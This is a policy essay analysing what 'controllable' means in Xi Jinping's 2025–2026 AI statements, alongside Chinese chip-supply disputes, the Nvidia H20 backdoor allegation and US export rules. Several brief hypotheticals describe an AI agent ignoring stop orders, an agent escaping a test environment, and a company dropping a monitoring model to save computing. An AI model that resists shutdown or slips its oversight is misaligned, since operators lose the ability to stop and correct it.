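On 17 July 2026 Xi spoke at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and this time the government published the full text. The Chinese original is on the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, and the official English version is Xi's *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (2026).

| Place in the speech | Chinese | Official English |
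|---|---|---|
| Opening of the second of four points | 确保安全可控 | "ensure that AI is secure and controllable" |
| Later in the same point | 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 | "ensure that AI is always under human control" |
| Passage on China's own policies | 确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控 | "make sure that AI is safe, secure and controllable" |
| Near the end | 防范失控的措施 | "measures to forestall loss of control" |

The character 控 (*kong*) appears in all four and nowhere else in the speech. In 失控 (*shikong*), it follows a verb meaning "to lose". Xi never used it about chips or suppliers, and the speech does not include the phrase *zizhu kekong*.

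In the second point of his July speech, Xi called for AI to be "a trusted tool for humanity" and warned of its "inherent and secondary risks". He listed almost the same measures as in April 2025, including laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In April their purpose was to ensure that AI was "safe, reliable and controllable", whereas in July it was to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. Xi did not define "controllable" in either speech, but he came close in July by replacing the earlier phrase with a reference to human control.

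Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. According to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), Xi had told Party leaders in January that China must not let the new technology "spiral out of control". The Star presents this as a warning about AI, but Arcesati says Xi was discussing future technologies in general.

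Right after the sentence on human control, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. He named no country, but the obvious target is the United States, which restricts chip exports on national security grounds. The passage that opens with "secure and controllable" therefore also touches on foreign supply.

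Xi introduced this complaint with 同时 ("at the same time"), which marks it as an additional request. It concerns how governments treat each other, and the United States could satisfy it by lifting every restriction without making an AI agent that ignored its operators any easier to stop. The placement still shows that Xi sees export controls as part of the argument about AI security. Foreign governments may find the complaint hard to accept from China, which buys computers from a list of "secure and reliable" domestic products.

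### One speech, two English phrases

In the official English text, AI must be "secure and controllable" in one place and "safe, secure and controllable" in another. A bilingual edition from Yunnan's foreign affairs office shows that the shorter phrase translates 安全可控 and the longer one translates 安全、可靠、可控, which adds *kekao*, "reliable".

The translators did not write "reliable". They may have translated *kekao* as "secure", but more likely they dropped it and translated *anquan* as both "safe" and "secure". At the start of the same passage, they translated a single *anquan* as "safety and security". Either way, the extra adjective in English does not mean that Xi added a separate demand about security.

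The English translation of that passage also makes Xi sound slightly more cautious than the Chinese original does. In Chinese, he said that China gives equal weight to development and *anquan*. In the English version, China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development".

Early in the speech, Xi asked how to guarantee *anquan* when algorithms take part in decisions. The official English version translates the word as "security", but *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), an unofficial translation by the AI model Claude that the newsletter Sinocism edited, uses "safety".

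### The October guidelines

On 9 October 2026 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued guidelines on "new quality productive forces", a term that Xi introduced in 2023 for growth based on advanced technology. Article 10 is about AI. In the Chinese text, *中共中央 国务院关于发展新质生产力的意见* (2026), it asks officials to do roughly the following, in this order:

1. Use AI to improve traditional industries, and speed up the use of products such as AI phones and humanoid robots.
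2. Achieve breakthroughs in basic theory and core technologies, and supply more computing power, algorithms and data.
3. Set up national test bases and applications suited to each industry.
4. Build systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, to ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable.

The last item repeats the April 2025 formula word for word. Xi's remarks at study sessions often reappear in policy like this. For example, official guidance on blockchain from 2021 quoted a 2019 session, according to an anonymous article in the newsletter ChinaTalk.

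*Kekong* appears only once in the whole document, in this formula. The Party and the cabinet wanted breakthroughs in core technology, and devoted another article to them, without calling the technology controllable. That fits the pattern of the two speeches. But it is weaker evidence than the April readout, because *zizhu kekong* does not appear at all and so there is no second phrase to compare. (*Zizhu* does appear on its own, in an instruction to balance autonomy with openness.)

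The October guidelines also separate the two concerns by only one sentence, compared with two paragraphs in April. Reuters' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* (2026) puts "safe, reliable and controllable" in its first sentence and the drive for self-sufficiency in the next, so a reader could easily take the phrase as part of that drive.

### Can a readout bear this much interpretation?

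The argument so far depends on the words around "controllable" and the measures that officials attach to it. One objection is that a readout is too short to support this kind of reading. Study sessions last about two hours, according to ChinaTalk, and outsiders get only a summary of Xi's closing remarks. Xi may have discussed chips and runaway AI together, and a Xinhua editor may have put them in separate paragraphs.

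The July speech is available both in full and in a short official version, and comparing them shows how much a summary can distort. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) reduces the second point to two sentences, omitting laws, monitoring, emergency response and misuse. The first sentence calls for secure and controllable AI. In the second, Xi stresses human control and urges everyone to oppose overstretching national security. Someone who read only this version might reasonably conclude that "controllable" was mostly about American export controls.

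The objection is serious, but the April readout did keep the measures next to each phrase, and the Party and the cabinet repeated one of those pairings exactly in October. Party officials also prepare these sessions carefully. A professor who lectured at one in 2013 said the preparation took more than three months, and ChinaTalk reports that there can be up to three dress rehearsals. After that much preparation, carelessness in the published text would be surprising. Even if an editor did separate the two phrases, the separation still reflects how the Party wanted other officials to understand them.

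### Can one phrase serve both aims?

Kevin Neville, a writer and researcher, groups "controllability" with "self-reliance" and "grasping the initiative" in his contribution to DigiChina's collection on the April session. He sees all three as signs of pressure from American chip controls, the need for better hardware and software, and the prospect of the world's technology splitting into blocs. He is right about *zizhu kekong*. But in CSET's translation, the noun "controllability" appears only in the paragraph on risk, where Xi did not mention chips. If Neville meant that passage, it does not support his interpretation.

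The system of monitoring, early warning and emergency response that Xi asked for could also help with an interruption of supply. If the US government ordered a chip company to stop sending software updates to its Chinese customers, for example, a monitoring office in Beijing could warn the hospitals and banks that use the chips and help them move their most important work to other machines.

Xi's word "inherent" (内生) is similarly hard to interpret. TC260 uses the same word for a class of risks that includes blocked supplies of chips and software. Arcesati reads it instead as a possible sign that Xi is worried about flaws in the design of models. Wagner and Zhou note that Xi named no particular risk in April. They think it plausible, but unconfirmed, that the session covered the dangers of the most advanced AI.

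The formula is therefore broad enough for an official to include supply under it. But concern about supply doesn't explain why Xi also attached ethical standards and a rule that AI must stay under human control, since neither would help a hospital that had stopped receiving updates. The evidence supports reading the formula in these speeches as mainly about the safety and control of AI systems themselves, though it doesn't show that officials always exclude supply.

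The day before the July speech, the Party's main theory journal published an essay that, in Arcesati's account, seems to favour a wider definition of human control, one that includes preserving human judgement and power as well as the ability to stop a machine. For example, a judge might be able to overrule an AI system at any time but have relied on it for so long that he no longer knows how to weigh evidence. An engineer would probably say that he still had control, but under the wider definition he would have lost part of it.

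Arcesati adds that "control" in Chinese AI policy can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She is not convinced that Chinese leaders worry in the same way as foreign safety researchers about alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. Helen Toner, of CSET, found the April readout strikingly similar to older Party statements. The readout did not mention large language models, agents or artificial general intelligence, although all three had become common subjects elsewhere.

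### Words for foreigners and words at home

Xi gave the July speech in front of foreign heads of state, so he may have chosen his words to appeal to them. Xiaomeng Lu, of the consultancy Eurasia Group, argues that Chinese leaders have more reason to show they share foreign concerns about safety now that Chinese models are close to the best American ones. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, describe a longer cycle, in which the balance between control and growth shifts with how China sees its own technology and economy. If they are right, the language of control could fade again when officials feel less confident about growth.

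The setting probably affected the speech. In Shanghai, Xi talked about open source and cooperation and did not repeat his call for independent and controllable hardware. The setting explains that omission better than it explains the three-part formula, which he had already used with the Politburo. Lu also notes that Xi gave AI safety more attention than usual at a national science and technology conference a few days earlier.

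Chinese media then repeated the July wording for domestic readers. Two days after the speech, Xinhua used Xi's line about secure and controllable AI as the title of a commentary, *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026). On 1 December, the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, quoted the same line in *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026), a theory article about building a "secure and controllable" system for AI development.

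Local plans are more persuasive evidence than newspaper articles, because a city has little reason to write its plans for foreigners. Chongqing's draft "AI+" plan for 2026 to 2030 has a chapter called "Ensure that AI is secure and controllable", with four sections on law, risk prevention and supervision, the foundations of AI security, and shared governance. The plan covers core technology in a different chapter, on independent innovation, and computing power in a third. The title of the section on foundations is broad enough to cover domestic equipment, but otherwise the planners divided the subject much as Xi did in April 2025.

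The State Council's 2025 opinions on "AI+" list "secure and controllable" as the last of five working principles, after "open sharing". The list gives almost no context, so the phrase is less clear here and could mean several things.

English translations can also make Xi seem closer to foreign safety researchers than he is. Scott Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, thought the phrase "global public good" in accounts of the April session was borrowed from a 2024 statement by Chinese and foreign experts on AI safety. ChinaTalk replies that Xi said "international", that Xinhua mistranslated the word in its English report, and that he was talking about sharing AI's benefits. CSET and CSIS also translate the word as "international". Singer's other evidence, Xi's description of the risks as unprecedented and his call for specific measures, does not depend on this phrase.

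### The four questions

| Question | "Independent and controllable", April 2025 | "Safe, reliable and controllable" and "secure and controllable", 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What is to be controlled? | AI chips and basic software | AI itself |
| By whom? | China | Humans, with the state writing the rules |
| Against whom or what? | By implication, foreign suppliers and governments | Inherent and secondary risks, misuse and loss of control |
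| How can anyone check? | Xi set no test, though the state purchasing lists provide one for some products | Monitoring and early warning, with no stated test |

The last row is the weakest part of Xi's case for controllable AI. A monitoring system can show that an agent has ignored an order to stop, but only after the fact. According to the researcher Samm Sacks, participants at smaller meetings during the Shanghai conference discussed whether humanoid robots should have identity numbers from manufacture to the end of their use, so that officials could monitor them. These numbers would help an inspector identify a robot that had injured a warehouse worker, but not determine whether the worker could have switched it off.

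Kendra Schaefer, of the research firm Trivium China, expects the July speech to lead to more pre-release testing of models' capabilities and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may release. According to Lu, China's rules in July 2026 concentrated on the safety of applications and imposed only modest requirements on the underlying models.

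## Foreign chips and foreign models, 2025 to 2026

In April 2025 Xi asked for AI hardware and basic software free of foreign interference. The CAC raised a concern of that kind on 31 July, when it summoned Nvidia, the American company whose chips Chinese AI developers most wanted, to explain "backdoor safety risks" in its H20 chip (Fortune, 2025).

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the United States restricted exports of better chips in 2023. The US government also blocked H20 sales in April 2025, then allowed them again in July. According to Deutsche Welle's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞* (2025), Nvidia had just ordered 300,000 more H20s from its manufacturer, so a lot of money depended on the CAC's opinion.

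### What the CAC alleged

The CAC gave two grounds in its statement, which appears in English in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). It said that American lawmakers had called for exported chips to have "tracking and location" features, and that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. The CAC published no test result and described no flaw in the H20 itself.

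The first ground was accurate. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton had proposed a bill to require location checks on export-controlled AI chips, and in July the White House had promised to explore such checks in its AI Action Plan. But these proposals were mainly about locating chips to catch smugglers, and a location check does not have to include an off switch.

One way to verify a chip's location is to time its reply to a server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a request and receives a signed reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 km away, so it can't be in China. This check reveals the chip's rough position but gives the server no control over the chip unless the maker also programs it to stop working when it fails the check. The CAC therefore had reason to ask whether Nvidia had programmed its chips to do this,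 though it offered no evidence that Nvidia had.

The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. All three allow officials to summon a company when they find significant risks, and Geopolitechs notes that a summons is not normally a penalty. The summons provisions did not quite fit Nvidia, which was selling hardware, because they cover network operators and companies that process data. The possible fines were small. A failed cybersecurity review would have cost Nvidia far more, as it had Micron, but the CAC did not announce a review.

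Ten days before the summons, the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, had warned that foreign manufacturers might build backdoors into chips and devices. The ministry suggested that people in sensitive posts use "domestically developed controllable chips" (Geopolitechs' translation). Even after Xi had used "controllable" for the risks of AI, security officials still applied the word to chips in its older sense. The ministry also recommended regular updates, checks of device logs and monitoring for unusual traffic, all of which an operator can do with a chip from any country.

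Nvidia denied the allegation the same day and then at more length in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It argued that any hacker who discovered a secret switch could use it, and cited the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. These are good reasons not to build a backdoor, but they don't prove that the H20 has none. Nvidia mentioned independent validation as good practice but published no results for the H20.

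Proving that a chip has no backdoor is very hard. Suppose a chip shuts down when it receives one particular 128-bit code. A tester who tried a billion codes a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. Inspecting the design and comparing it with the finished chip would be more promising, but few companies would hand over what that requires. An operator can reduce the danger by disconnecting its servers from the internet, which keeps outside signals away from the chip, but this does not show whether a backdoor exists.

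### Why a remote switch is a problem on both readings

If "secure and controllable" is read as a requirement about supply, a foreign off switch is one of the worst flaws a chip can have, because it would let Nvidia, or the US government through Nvidia, shut down a Chinese hospital's computers after the hospital had paid for them.

It is also a problem on the system reading, because the people running an AI system should decide when and how it stops. Suppose a power company uses an AI agent to move electricity between two cities, and a second model on the same chips watches for mistakes. If an outsider shuts down the chips halfway through a transfer, the agent and the monitor both stop, and the transfer is left unfinished. The company's engineers would have wanted the agent to finish or reverse the transfer before stopping.

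NVIDIA described a hard-wired switch as a "permanent flaw beyond user control", which is close to the CAC's idea of product control in the 2018 standard. Both sides objected to such switches in principle but disagreed about whether NVIDIA's chips had one. A location check that could not stop the chip would trouble an official who wanted to hide where China's chips are, but it would not make an AI model harder to direct.

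### Limits on buying and renting chips

Within two weeks of the summons, Chinese officials had sent notices discouraging a range of firms from using the H20, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The notices were guidance rather than a ban, and the advice was strongest for government work and anything related to national security.

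The reported limits on state-funded data centres were stricter. In November 2025 Reuters, citing two unnamed sources, reported that officials had required new data centres with any state money to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and officials would decide on the others case by case. The 30% cut-off makes more sense as a way to limit the cost of switching suppliers, much like the uneven quotas for banks in 2015, than as a defence against backdoors. If backdoors were the main worry, the nearly finished centres should have come first, because they would be in use soonest.

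American policy pushed the same way. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, filed a rule on remote access to advanced chips. BIS (2026) gave the purpose as stopping companies from getting around export limits by using data centres in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it has two main parts that affect Chinese access to computing:

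- A licence is necessary for advanced chips in any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China.
- Exports of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers.

A hypothetical company in Hangzhou owns 2,000 H20 chips and rents 20,000 better Nvidia chips in Malaysia through a Singapore subsidiary. Under the rule, the Malaysian data centre needs a licence because the subsidiary's ultimate parent is Chinese. If Washington refuses the licence, the company loses access to the rented chips, while those in Hangzhou keep working. The CAC had worried that chips could be disabled remotely through a switch hidden in the hardware, but a change in the law can also cut off access to rented chips.

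China's Commerce Ministry objected on 17 November that the rule interfered with normal trade and disrupted supply chains. Tao Mingyang (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, also reports a halt in shipments of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200. Nvidia forecast $130 billion in revenue for its next quarter, including no data-centre computing revenue from China.

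### Training and running models on Chinese chips

How much this matters depends on what Chinese chips can do instead. In *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, a June 2026 article for the *South China Morning Post*, Shen (2026) found that Chinese chips were widely used for inference, but that none of China's top models was known to have been pre-trained on them. Inference means running the finished model for users. Pre-training, in which a model learns basic patterns from huge amounts of data, takes the most computing.

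The more impressive claims since then come mostly from the *Global Times*, a Party-owned newspaper. The figures here are from *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) and *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen Qingrui, 2026).

| Model or software | Developer | What it did on Chinese chips | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | Full training | 50,000 chips |
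| Xing4.1-Preview | China Telecom | Pre-training through to inference | 8,192 Huawei Ascend 910C chips |
| Seed-OSS | ByteDance | Pre-training | Not given |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Zhipu (Z.ai) | Inference, in a trial before release | 100,000 chips |
| DeepInfer | DeepSeek | Inference, on Ascend chips | 138 tokens a second for each user |

Chen Qingrui presents the Zhipu trial as evidence that companies increasingly use domestic chips for training, but Zhipu's statement was about running the model. The trial's 100,000 chips processed 62 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in total. According to Chen's article, China used about 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, so the trial's total equaled about three hours of national use.

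The training claims are more important and harder to check. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 finished training in June, the same month as Shen's article, so Shen either wrote before the claim appeared or did not count LongCat among the top models. In November, China Telecom livestreamed more than 8,000 Ascend chips at work for three days. The livestream is better evidence than a press release, but viewers could not tell from it whether other chips had also contributed. A finished model's weights do not normally show which chips trained it, either.

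Xing4.1-Preview also needs less computing than its size suggests, because it uses only about 17 billion of its 285 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) for each token. Engineers from Huawei and China Telecom had to adapt the design to the Ascend chips, which are strong overall but weaker at some kinds of calculation. Their changes raised training speed by 15 to 30%.

Claims about inference are easier to believe because outsiders can test some of them. DeepSeek published the code of DeepInfer, so anyone with the right Huawei chips can run it. Chi and Xu report that each chip brought in about 118 yuan ($17.60) of revenue an hour at off-peak prices. Analysts took this as proof that domestic chips can support a lasting service, but the figure doesn't show a profit because it leaves out the cost of the chip, electricity and staff.

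Developers describe computing power as a serious limit. On 6 December 2026 Yan Junjie, founder of the Shanghai company MiniMax, gave its new M4 model 50 out of 100 and blamed most of the missing points on a shortage of computing power. Although a founder has some reason to blame hardware, he had little to gain from scoring his own model so low on the day he presented it.

MiniMax had redesigned M4 so that its calculations use only about 0.2% of the data. With a 100,000-token document, for example, the model might compare each new token with about 200 earlier ones instead of all of them. Yan said such changes had made M4 55 times as efficient as it was two months earlier. Good engineering can evidently make up for some missing chips, though a competitor with more chips can use the same methods.

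Even analysts quoted in the *Global Times* expect the shortage to last. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms specialist, said in Tao Mingyang's article that the gap between the best American and Chinese models "could persist for quite some time", and named the most advanced chip-making machines as a bottleneck. At most, the evidence shows that China can run many models without Nvidia and can now train some large ones. It does not show that Chinese chips could replace foreign supply for the very best models.

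Domestic supply can also create a new dependence. CAICT found that each chip family has its own fairly closed software, so moving a model from one to another is expensive. A company that leaves Nvidia for Huawei may be just as dependent on its new supplier. Under the 2018 standard, exploiting that dependence would count against the supplier. FlagOS, open-source software from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is an attempt to make switching easier. It connects 35 AI chips from 21 makers, and developers can adapt a new model to 12 of them within a day.

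### Chen Yixin on foreign models

Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, wrote about foreign models in the CAC's magazine on 13 September 2026. *JRJ*, a Chinese financial site, published his list of six risks in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026). In order, the risks are political security, cyberattacks, spying and leaks, foreign technology monopolies, damage to social governance, and changes in warfare.

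In discussing cyberattacks, Chen Yixin named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade". Models like these can find software flaws in bulk, link them into a route through a network and carry out complicated attacks with little human help. Chen said this seriously endangered China's critical information infrastructure. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, points out that Chen did not claim anyone had used either model against China, and adds that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had given a similar warning about advanced AI in June.

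This problem differs from that of the H20. Even if a Chinese power company removes every foreign chip and refuses every foreign model, a hacker abroad can still use an American model to look for flaws in the company's Chinese software. Unfamiliar software may slow the hacker at first, but if hundreds of power companies move to the same approved system, one flaw could expose all of them. The company protects itself by finding and fixing flaws before the hacker finds them, and for that it might well want a model as good as the hacker's.

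Domestic supply is a much better answer to the leaks that Chen Yixin described, in which some people in China sent sensitive information abroad by putting it into foreign AI products. An engineer who asks about a dam's control system using a chatbot on a company server in Chengdu does not send the plans abroad. But the minister also complained that open-source agents such as OpenClaw, which users can install on their own machines, could let outsiders take over a device. Keeping the software in China does not prevent this if its permissions are too broad.

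According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he asked for these measures, among others:

- closer coordination between departments and stronger security reviews;
- a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warnings;
- more research into the principles and key technologies of AI, including chips and software;
- faster work on laws for AI research, development, use and supervision.

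Only the research on chips and software is clearly about supply, and even that could improve security. His six risks do not include loss of control, which TC260 featured prominently in version 3.0 of its framework the next day. The difference probably reflects the ministry's job of catching spies and protecting the Party.

The proposed laws could still affect how AI behaves. In *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests*, an opinion piece for a privacy association, the lawyer Hengesbaugh quotes the minister's call for stronger legal responsibility for AI companies. He argues that developers would have to ask what might happen to them personally if an agent escaped a test environment and broke into a government office. Fear of punishment is a decent reason to test an agent properly, but the quoted passage concentrates on algorithm security, data, ethics and privacy, and does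 not require companies to show that a system stops when told to.

The four questions have different answers for chips and models:

| Question | Foreign chips | Foreign models |
|---|---|---|
| What is to be controlled? | The H20 and other imported AI chips | Foreign AI products in Chinese use, and the networks that foreign models could help attack |
| By whom? | Chinese users, under state supervision | State agencies and the operators of important networks |
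| Against whom or what? | Nvidia and the US government | Foreign spies, hackers and careless users at home |
| How is it checked? | Documents from Nvidia, with no published test | Security reviews and monitoring, much of it still only proposed |

### Would Chinese chips make a model obey?

Suppose the power company's agent, running on H20 chips, ignores an order to stop in 3 of every 1,000 trials. The company then replaces the H20s with Huawei chips and loads the same model. Small differences in rounding may change an occasional word in the output, but the company should still expect about 3 failures per 1,000 trials, because the agent's behavior comes from the weights set in training, and those have not changed.

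The switch may still be worth making, but how much safer domestic supply makes an AI system depends on which risk was larger to begin with. Suppose the company estimates a 2% yearly chance of a foreign shutdown and a 5% chance of a serious failure by the agent. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is 6.9%. Chinese chips might cut the first risk to almost nothing, which would leave a total of about 5%. For a company that faced a 10% chance of a shutdown and a 1% chance of an agent failure, the same change would cut the total from 10.9% to about 1%.

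Domestic chips could make better control possible later, because Chinese regulators can order Huawei to open a design for inspection or to build in a stop that only the customer can use, and Huawei would find it hard to refuse. But regulators would have to give that order. A Chinese manufacturer could hide a remote switch as easily as an American manufacturer could, and the certificates for domestic AI chips do not test whether a model on the chip will stop.

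Official media do not usually claim that domestic supply is enough. Xinhua's July 2026 commentary on Xi's speech lists the same laws and monitoring systems for keeping AI under human control as Xi did. It does not include Chinese chips among them, and it mentions foreign technology barriers separately, as an obstacle to cooperation.

A shortage of computing power could even make control worse for a while. For example, a company with 1,000 chips might use 100 of them to run a second model that checks everything its agent does. If it can't buy more chips, it will be tempted to drop the checker and use those 100 to serve about 11% more customers.
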